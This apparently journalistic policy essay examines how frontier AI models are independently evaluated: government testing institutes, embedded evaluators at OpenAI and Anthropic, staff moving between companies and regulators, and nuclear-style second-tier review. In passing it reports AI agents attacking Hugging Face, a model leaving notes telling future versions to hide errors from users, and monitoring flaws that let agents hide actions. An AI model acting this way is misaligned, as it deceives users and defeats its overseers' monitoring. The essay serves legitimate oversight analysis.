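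The two problems can also combine. Some critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings out of deference to the technology industry. A company could then lobby those officials without needing any influence over the testers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, had already warned that overzealous testing by any organisation could slow deployment. No public evidence so far shows that a company asked the White House to suppress a CAISI report.

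The administration's reasons may also be innocent. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because the centre's tests had little influence on the decisions about Mythos. But even with more influence inside the White House, the centre would still need to publish its findings, because outsiders can't otherwise see whether officials followed the testers' advice or overruled it.

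A bipartisan bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. The bill would better protect the centre from politicians but would do less to reduce its dependence on developers, because the centre would largely continue its present work.

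### American testers first

Political control in Washington also began to affect the British institute in September 2026, when the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

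The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partner countries. This is a reasonable concern when a model can find ways into government computers. The policy did not rule out all British testing, and UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with it if American testers had finished first. But Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on 22 September, and if the British testers had to wait until after a release, their advice would come too late to influence it.

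In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which credits The Telegraph. Narayan then announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume permanent access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

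The pressure in this episode came from a foreign government, and the companies appear to have been following its request, so this was not regulatory capture. It could still affect the institute's judgement. If British ministers have to lobby Washington for access, UK AISI may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the White House, even if it would not hesitate to embarrass OpenAI. Nothing it has published so far suggests that it has held back for this reason.

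### What happens to the drafts?

NIST announced the purpose of the May agreements but not their terms. The announcement does not specify a minimum time for testing, or whether a developer may read a report before publication or ask for changes. It reports a total of more than 40 evaluations but does not list the models or the results, so outsiders cannot work out how often the centre found a serious problem, or whether it published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones.

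UK AISI publishes findings from its evaluations, but there is no public record of how its drafts changed after developers saw them. Showing a developer a draft is useful because the developer may notice that the testers used the wrong settings, or that a passage would teach criminals how to get around a safeguard. But the developer may also ask for milder wording or more time to respond, and testers who want access to its next model may well agree.

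The published report would look the same whether the institute removed a finding because the developer had shown it to be wrong or because the institute wanted to protect its access.

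## Who sets the terms when evaluators work inside an AI company?

In one case, outsiders know something about how a report changed after the developer read it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Reuters reports that the researchers edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. The researchers said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

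Information capture starts from this kind of pressure, though evaluators rarely admit to it. Time was short too. OpenAI first offered two days on site, which grew to six over three visits, and a fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

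An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with some of an employee's access. By autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to accept embedded evaluators.

### From the September pledges to the November agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

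These promises went well beyond existing practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about the evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Anthropic soon named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. The same month, evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

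At the end of September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page accord listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but did not specify how to conduct the reviews. Companies and evaluators still had to negotiate all the terms that would make a review independent.

Two people familiar with those negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Because the sources were anonymous, it is hard to say how far either company had retreated from its pledge.

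Both companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a company's secret training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, an evaluator can hardly explain the problem without describing the method.

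OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of their work concerns alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend.

| | What it examines | Does OpenAI pay it? | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Yes | Two reports, after redactions |
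| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | No | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No | A report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Yes | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

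OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The newsletter thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce makes the difference clear in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, where it says it expects to see information that outside evaluators have not generally had but does not consider its access "employee-like".

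METR also got less than it wanted. In October it had proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". However, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire's job is different because OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve the models. That work may be valuable, but it is closer to consultancy than to review.

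### The Apollo agreement as an assurance plan

The agreement with Apollo amounts to an assurance plan, with Apollo as the judge. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors:

- training did not encourage subversion;
- demanding tests do not provoke it;
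- models have not attempted it when OpenAI used them internally;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This list alone probably doesn't show that OpenAI set the agenda. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before the agreement, had already proposed building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Apollo has also long been interested in subversion. OpenAI says the assessors contributed to its general rules for embedded work, so the two sides seem to have co-designed the plan.

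However, according to thezvi, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could confirm all four claims even if OpenAI ignored a rule about when to stop a release, and nobody would have broken the agreement.

Apollo can see relevant code and training data, records of training runs, and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the access covers only the claims, models and periods on which the two sides have agreed. Suppose models attempted subversion in two of the past twelve months, and the two sides, without knowing this, picked three months for Apollo to examine. The chance that both bad months fall outside those three is (10 × 9 × 8)/(12 × 11 × 10), or about 55%. If the company knew which months were bad, it could make sure the agreement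 excluded them. Apollo could then accurately report that it found no attempts in the period it examined, and readers could easily be more reassured than they should be.

OpenAI may withhold information within the agreed scope if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But unfavourable evidence will often be commercially sensitive too, and OpenAI makes the initial decision about whether it is sensitive.

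OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can still publish the conclusion and explain how the redaction affects it, and it will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

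They are a real safeguard because they give OpenAI a reason not to withhold evidence. If Apollo reports that it could not assess the third claim because OpenAI withheld the records, readers can draw their own conclusions. But readers still can't check a conclusion when its evidence is missing, and have to trust Apollo instead. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, can read the full reports and question the evaluators. This lets someone besides Apollo review the evidence, though the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

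The rights work best when Apollo knows what information is missing. The FAA could not have complained that Boeing was withholding the ten-second simulator result, because it did not know the result existed. With six people on site for four months, Apollo is better placed, but it too can report a refusal only if it has thought to ask for the information.

Payment is a smaller worry. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the organisation charges a fair market price, never accepts payment that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of it. These rules deal well with payment for a particular result, but they do less about the incentive to please a company in the hope of another contract. An unpaid evaluator such as METR also needs OpenAI to invite it back.

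### Who may talk to the evaluators?

Employees are the people most likely to tell an evaluator about things she hasn't asked about. Apollo can suggest which staff it wants to talk to, but it can talk only to those OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, in which employees discuss their work.

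OpenAI's rule about unauthorised staff resembles Boeing's old rule on contact with the FAA, a rule Congress has since banned. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list of authorised staff.

Even an authorised conversation has limited use in a report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in March. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule usefully keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but a request for attestation may also reveal to OpenAI's managers who has been talking.

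Employees had particular reason to worry about that in the autumn of 2026, because OpenAI had just dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

Balesni, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI had instead cited her access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for work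 and had been unable to get the IT department to remove.

OpenAI said all three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo the company shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". METR declined to comment.

The two accounts of Balesni's and Korbak's dismissals don't fully conflict, since an employee can break an information rule by talking to an evaluator. Without knowing what they passed on, outsiders can't judge whether the company enforced a sensible rule or used it as a pretext. Either way, an engineer still at the company who has heard only that two people lost their jobs over contact with METR has reason to say as little as possible to Apollo.

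A list of authorised employees could help a little, because those on it have the company's permission to talk. It wouldn't help an unlisted engineer who knows something the listed employees don't.

Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, though Altman had already promised them far more.

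### Anthropic's terms for known and new evaluators

Anthropic told Reuters in October that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work and establish a relationship with the company.

| | Anthropic, known evaluators | Anthropic, new evaluators | OpenAI and Apollo |
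|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the conclusions? | The evaluator | The evaluator, subject to Anthropic's approval of the report | Apollo |
| What can the company stop? | It says the evaluator decides what to publish | The whole report | Confidential details, including evidence |

On paper, known evaluators have the best terms and new ones the worst. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase about editorial control, even if the reason for it is sound. New evaluators do make mistakes, but Anthropic could correct these by commenting on drafts, without a veto. A new firm must also produce reports that Anthropic approves before it gets the freedom of a known one, and it may learn from this what Anthropic likes.

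The comparison is uneven because Anthropic was describing its position during talks, while OpenAI and Apollo have signed an agreement. Confidentiality clauses may also reduce the freedom Anthropic describes. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and reported that AI companies already use such language in some contracts.

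### Is embedding a route to capture?

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few powerful companies, which leaves it open to industry capture. They see early signs of capture in the growing habit of calling evaluators "embedded" assessors. They expect that if evaluation on the companies' terms becomes normal, it will serve a narrow purpose centred on developers, and hospitals, employers and others who use AI will go without the evaluations they need. Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

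The November agreements partly support this worry about agenda-setting. All four projects concern OpenAI's models and safeguards, and OpenAI had to agree to the scope of each. But Kalkar and colleagues describe a risk and do not show that any evaluator has softened a judgement. METR, for example, asked for a broad survey and accepted a study of one training run, which reflects its weak bargaining power. It would be capture if METR came to believe, or to tell the public, that one run was enough.

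The argument for placing evaluators inside an AI company is that some evidence is available only there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contends that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and safety also depends on procedures that outsiders never see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI now pays it to work inside the company, but the argument is still strong. OpenAI itself has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the final model might never learn of this.

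METR and Redwood provided more direct evidence in a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on the company's devices with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Outsiders probably could not have found these. OpenAI says it has since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the repairs.

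The terms of that pilot were worse than its results. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Apollo and Transluce have since won the right to tell readers when restrictions affect their conclusions.

An evaluator can work inside a company without the company setting the terms, so both sides of this argument can be right. For example, Congress gave inspection powers to the panel that reviewed aircraft manufacturers. No one has given AI evaluators comparable powers at OpenAI, so for now they must choose between limited access on the company's terms and hardly any access to how it trains its models. Accepting limited access seems sensible as long as they say publicly what they could not see.

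The November pilots have yet to test how well this works. Apollo has not announced when its four months begin, and Transluce's six weeks start in early December. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's report will tell readers what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

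## Does movement of staff between AI companies and testing institutes weaken review?

Apollo and METR depend on OpenAI for access. A tester at a government institute may also depend on AI companies for her next job, because few other employers need her skills or pay as much for them. Many senior testers came from those companies. Political scientists call this movement in both directions the revolving door. They worry that a reviewer will see things as her old employer does, or will try to please a future one.

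### Who has moved

UK AISI has hired from AI companies since the beginning. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI until 2023, then left to become the institute's chief technology officer (Civil Service World, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023 to become a research director at the institute, and later became its chief scientist. The institute says its technical staff of more than 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The U.S. commerce secretary appointed Paul Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at the new American institute (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

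The best-known move in the other direction is that of Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director. While she ran it, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. Insurance Journal reports that she left in February 2025, shortly after the change of president. She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. This sequence isn't evidence that she favoured Anthropic, though it looks awkward, because the institute made the same kind of agreement with OpenAI, which did not hire her.

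Other leaders have gone elsewhere. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026. His successor, Henry de Zoete, was a government adviser and technology founder, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Irving announced he would start a non-profit. We can't tell from a few prominent careers how often ordinary testers move to companies.

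Someone's past employer is also a poor guide to how they will judge. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a company, which has more computing power and deeper access to models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders", a subtler influence than loyalty. He thinks company safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

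This is only Irving's view of research, and he doesn't say it affected any evaluation. But it suggests that a recruit may bring her former company's sense of which problems matter, even if she doesn't want to protect the company. It also suggests that the effect can wear off, since Irving changed his mind while working for the government.

Leung's present duties can conflict, whoever employed her before. As the prime minister's AI adviser, she divides her time between Downing Street and the institute. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, gives her the task of helping Britain both "unlock the benefits" of AI and prepare for its effects. She must therefore promote AI while also helping to test it.

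### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but the choice was reversed within days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. ABC News says the government hired him and then fired him.

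Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The Information reports that Anthropic had also aggravated Trump officials working on AI by hiring several former Biden staffers.

Burns had reportedly given up his Anthropic equity before taking the job. That removed the most obvious conflict of interest, because he would no longer gain if a favourable test raised the company's value. US ethics rules would probably still have barred him from Anthropic's evaluations for a year unless the department authorised him to take part. This would have been awkward for the head of a centre that tests only a few companies' models, but a deputy could have signed the reports on Anthropic's models.

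Removing him therefore went well beyond what the conflict rules seem to have required. There was an ethical argument for it, since outsiders might doubt a report on Anthropic from a centre run by one of the company's former employees. But White House officials worried mainly about conflicts could have asked him to step aside from Anthropic's cases.

His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. The episode may well discourage other researchers from applying, since they could give up valuable shares for a public job and then lose it within a week because of where they used to work.

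### Pleasing an employer or impressing one

Suppose Maria Lund hopes the pump company will hire her one day. She might accept 300 bench runs instead of 3,000 so that its managers remember her as reasonable. Or she might work late until she discovers that the flow sensor drifts, because finding such a fault would show the company that she is worth hiring.

Economists call the lenient version rent-seeking and the diligent one the human capital hypothesis. The same ambition could lead to either, so we can't predict much about how strict Lund will be from knowing that she wants a job at the company. What the company would pay for matters more. She has a reason to be strict if it wants engineers who can find faults, and a reason to be lenient if it wants friends at the regulator.

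Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked patent examiners' decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office to their later jobs. They found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, which they took as evidence of leniency.

That result would mean little if those firms simply filed better applications. Researchers can deal with this problem by comparing examiners as well as firms. These invented grant rates show how:

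| | Applications from Firm A | Applications from other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner whom Firm A later hires | 80% | 70% |
| Other examiners | 72% | 68% |

The examiner's grant rate is 10 percentage points higher for Firm A than for other firms. Her colleagues' rate is also 4 points higher for Firm A, perhaps because its applications are better. That leaves 6 points to be explained by her connection with the firm.

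Even this comparison can't prove that the examiner was lenient because she wanted a job at the firm. She may have granted its patents and later applied there because she sincerely admired its work. But two findings by Tabakovic and Wollmann make that explanation harder to defend. Much of the leniency went to firms that might have hired the examiner but did not, and the extra patents were of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

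Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US financial law, mostly did the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers who later joined private firms tended to have been tougher, as the human capital hypothesis predicts, though there was some evidence of leniency among those based in Washington.

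A third study, Makkai and Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), examined the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors and concluded that capture is not a single trait. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the difficulties homes face in meeting standards, and some lacked toughness, but an inspector with one of these attitudes did not necessarily have the others. Movement between industry and government was only weakly linked to any of them.

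### Which of these jobs is AI testing like?

The studies differ partly in who does the hiring. An SEC lawyer usually goes on to work for a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, rather than for a defendant, and the firm wants someone who knows how to win. A patent examiner decides many routine applications, mostly unnoticed, and the firms that may hire her benefit directly when she approves one.

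| | Who might hire the reviewer? | How visible is her work? | What would impress the employer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Firms with applications before her | Each decision attracts little notice | Knowledge of the system, and perhaps a friendly record |
| SEC lawyer | Law firms that defend the accused | Court cases are public, and opponents see her skill | Winning |
| AI tester | The few companies whose models she tests | Companies see her methods, while outsiders see only what the institute publishes | Finding weaknesses the company missed |

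The companies an AI tester reviews are her most likely future employers, as with patent examiners, and they can see how skilled she is, as with SEC lawyers. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards in an afternoon shows the developer a weakness it can still fix and demonstrates the skills it needs.

This incentive probably works less well for more disputed risks. Irving points out that testers can focus on breaking safeguards when developers agree on the threat and have built a defence, as with attempts to misuse a model for biological weapons. There is much less agreement about whether and how people might lose control of AI systems. A tester who warns about this can't point to a broken safeguard as proof. If she recommends delaying a release, a company may see her as obstructive rather than skilled.

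The hope of a company job may make testers search more thoroughly for fixable faults but treat findings that threaten a product more cautiously. Testers make small decisions that shape a result, such as how many attempts to allow or how strongly to word a conclusion. These are more like the decisions an examiner makes unnoticed than those made in a trial. Both points are inferences from other professions, because no comparable study of AI testers exists.

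Such a study would be difficult. Suppose testers normally report a serious weakness in 60% of models, but in only 50% of models from a company that later hires them. Researchers would need about 385 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. CAISI had completed just over 40 in total by May 2026. An institute could learn more by having two testers with different job prospects at the company score the same results separately.

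### What American law restricts

The strictest US rule, Section 208 of Title 18, makes it a crime for a federal employee to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects her own financial interests or those of her spouse or minor children. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but this exemption does not cover shares in a private company. An agency can also grant a waiver. A CAISI tester with stock in an AI developer would therefore normally have to sell it, give it up or stay out of that developer's evaluations.

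The same law applies once she starts negotiating for a job with a developer, and from then on she must recuse herself from matters that affect the company. A separate ethics regulation covers new federal employees who come from industry. For a year after leaving a company, they should generally stay out of specific cases involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, though the agency can let them take part when the government's need outweighs that concern.

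Section 207 restricts what a tester can do after leaving government, but it does not stop her from joining a company whose model she has just evaluated. It permanently bars her from contacting the government on the company's behalf about a specific case she worked on. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under her responsibility in her last year. Senior officials also can't lobby their old department on anyone's behalf for one year. These rules generally don't stop her from advising her new employer privately, including on how the institute tends to test, although she must still keep government secrets.

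These rules handle definite conflicts better than hopes of a future job. Lund has nothing to declare if she only thinks the pump company might hire her in three years. Yet the patent study found leniency toward firms that never hired the examiner. A rule that requires recusal only once job negotiations begin would miss most of that leniency.

### Britain after the 2025 reform

British civil servants must declare relevant financial interests, and their departments decide whether they need to sell shares or step aside. For up to two years after they leave, officials may need permission under the Business Appointment Rules to take an outside job. The government can impose a waiting period, restrict their work or forbid them to lobby for their new employer.

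Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on jobs that former ministers and the most senior civil servants wanted to take outside government. Critics had long complained that it could do little to anyone who ignored its advice. The government then abolished it, moving its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission and its work on former ministers to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards. The reform probably changed little for most of UK AISI's testers, because departments still decide the cases of less senior officials.

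In 2026, British officials had to handle a conflict of interest involving someone still in a public post. Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research and does not test companies' models before release. Officials learned on 31 July that he intended to take a job at Anthropic. According to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), they decided that he could do both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help it.

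Clifford's new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. He announced his resignation from ARIA on 6 September, saying he did not want the job to distract from the agency's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, reports that members of Parliament wanted to know how officials had cleared the conflict of interest.

Clifford stayed on until 6 November under tighter terms. He had to avoid any decision that could shape the wider AI sector to Anthropic's disproportionate benefit. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company and had to report to the department every two weeks. These terms are much more convincing than the originals because someone outside the agency could check whether they were working. They also show the limits of recusal for a leader, since so much of ARIA's research could affect AI companies. A tester, by contrast, can usually step aside from one company's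 model and test another.

There is no sign that Clifford used his position to help Anthropic. But the government knew about the conflict a month before the public did, and the arrangement ended only days after people learned of it and could object.

### What strict rules cost

A long waiting period would make a future company job less valuable and so reduce any temptation to earn it through leniency. It would also make working at the institute less attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an institute pays a researcher £150,000 a year and a company would pay her £500,000. Two years at the institute cost her £700,000 in lost pay, and a year's wait without work would raise that to £1.2 million. The government could pay her institute salary during the wait, reducing her loss to £1.05 million, but this would cost taxpayers £150,000 for each person who leaves.

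Rules on equity can be even more expensive for recruits, because shares in a successful AI company may be worth more than many years of public pay. Still, they are easier to justify than long waiting periods. A tester who owns part of a developer gains directly if its model does well, whereas a future job is uncertain, and being strict may help her get it.

Losing skilled testers can do more harm than a mild bias. Suppose an experienced tester from industry finds 50 of a model's 100 serious faults but plays down five to stay on good terms with the company, so she effectively reports 45. If strict rules drive her away and her replacement finds only 35, the public is worse off even if the replacement reports them all. This may not hold if the five faults she plays down are the ones that would have stopped the release.

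An institute could therefore apply its strictest rules to the few people who decide what a report concludes, and lighter rules to those who run the tests. If staff could not test a former employer's models, an institute with six specialists in a field, two recently from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, would still have four people to test each company's models. An institute with only two specialists, one from each company, would have one person for each test and nobody to check that person's work.

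## What can a second, separate review body add?

An institute with too few specialists to check each other's work could send its conclusions to a separate body that had no part in planning the tests. The nuclear industry has long experience of this arrangement, called second-tier review. In the United States, the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge whether a proposed reactor is safe, and then a panel of part-time experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reviews their judgement. The committee can't grant or refuse a licence. In its early years, its reports were internal, and its doubts about a reactor near Detroit did not stop the government from approving construction.

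### The Fermi reactor dispute of 1956

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a sodium-cooled fast breeder, far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, handled the application. The ACRS was then a panel the AEC had created on its own initiative.

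The committee told the AEC in an internal report that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run without endangering the public. It also doubted that the company could settle the safety questions by its planned start date and urged the AEC to do more experiments on this type of reactor.

According to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), the AEC would show the report to its congressional oversight committee only if the members kept it "administratively confidential", and it refused to give the state of Michigan a copy. Meanwhile, the AEC's chairman planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the agency had not yet decided on the permit. The AEC issued the permit in August 1956, adding the word "conditional" to show that the company had to resolve the doubts before operating the reactor.

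The AEC had a reasonable defence, since the company had agreed to run tests to answer the committee's questions and a construction permit doesn't allow a reactor to operate. But by the time the results arrived, the company would have spent a great deal on the plant, and an operating licence would have been much harder to refuse than the permit.

Congress objected strongly to the secrecy. In 1957 it wrote the committee into law, told it to review every application for a commercial power reactor, and made its reports public unless they contained classified information. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) reports that reactor manufacturers and insurance companies had testified that the committee was good for safety. Insurers had good reason to want a second opinion because they would have had to pay for accidents.

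When the company was ready to start the Fermi reactor, the advice of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was public. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the committee accepted the company's proposal to operate at 1 megawatt of heat. The committee expected the company's tests to supply the information needed before the reactor ran at its full 200 megawatts.

### How the committee works today

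The Atomic Energy Act allows the committee up to 15 members and sets no minimum. Members come from industry, universities, national laboratories and government. The NRC's commissioners usually appoint them to renewable four-year terms, according to PolicyRisk's *Join NRC's Unpaid Nuclear Safety Brain Trust*. Despite the title, the NRC pays members, and they received about $70,000 each on average in the 2023 financial year. They can work at most 130 days a year, and 23 full-time staff supported them in 2023.

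The NRC's staff write a draft safety evaluation of the reactor. While they work, small groups of committee members may question them and the developer. The full committee then discusses the draft and writes to the commissioners, to whom it reports directly. If it recommends any action, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they think no change is necessary. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

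Bowen and colleagues describe the staff's review as often compartmentalised and focused on compliance, while the committee looks at the safety of the plant as a whole. The 737 MAX lacked a review of the whole aircraft.

Over four recent years, 55% of the committee's meetings were fully open to the public, 38% had an open part followed by a closed session on companies' confidential information, and 7% were entirely closed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, members of the public can ask to speak. In September 2025, people from Michigan called in to a meeting about restarting the Palisades nuclear plant, which had shut in 2022. The plant had cracks in its steam generator tubes. The committee found the restart plan sound, but it warned that conditions peculiar to Palisades might have made the cracking worse and advised the staff on how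 to deal with it.

### One design that changed and one that did not

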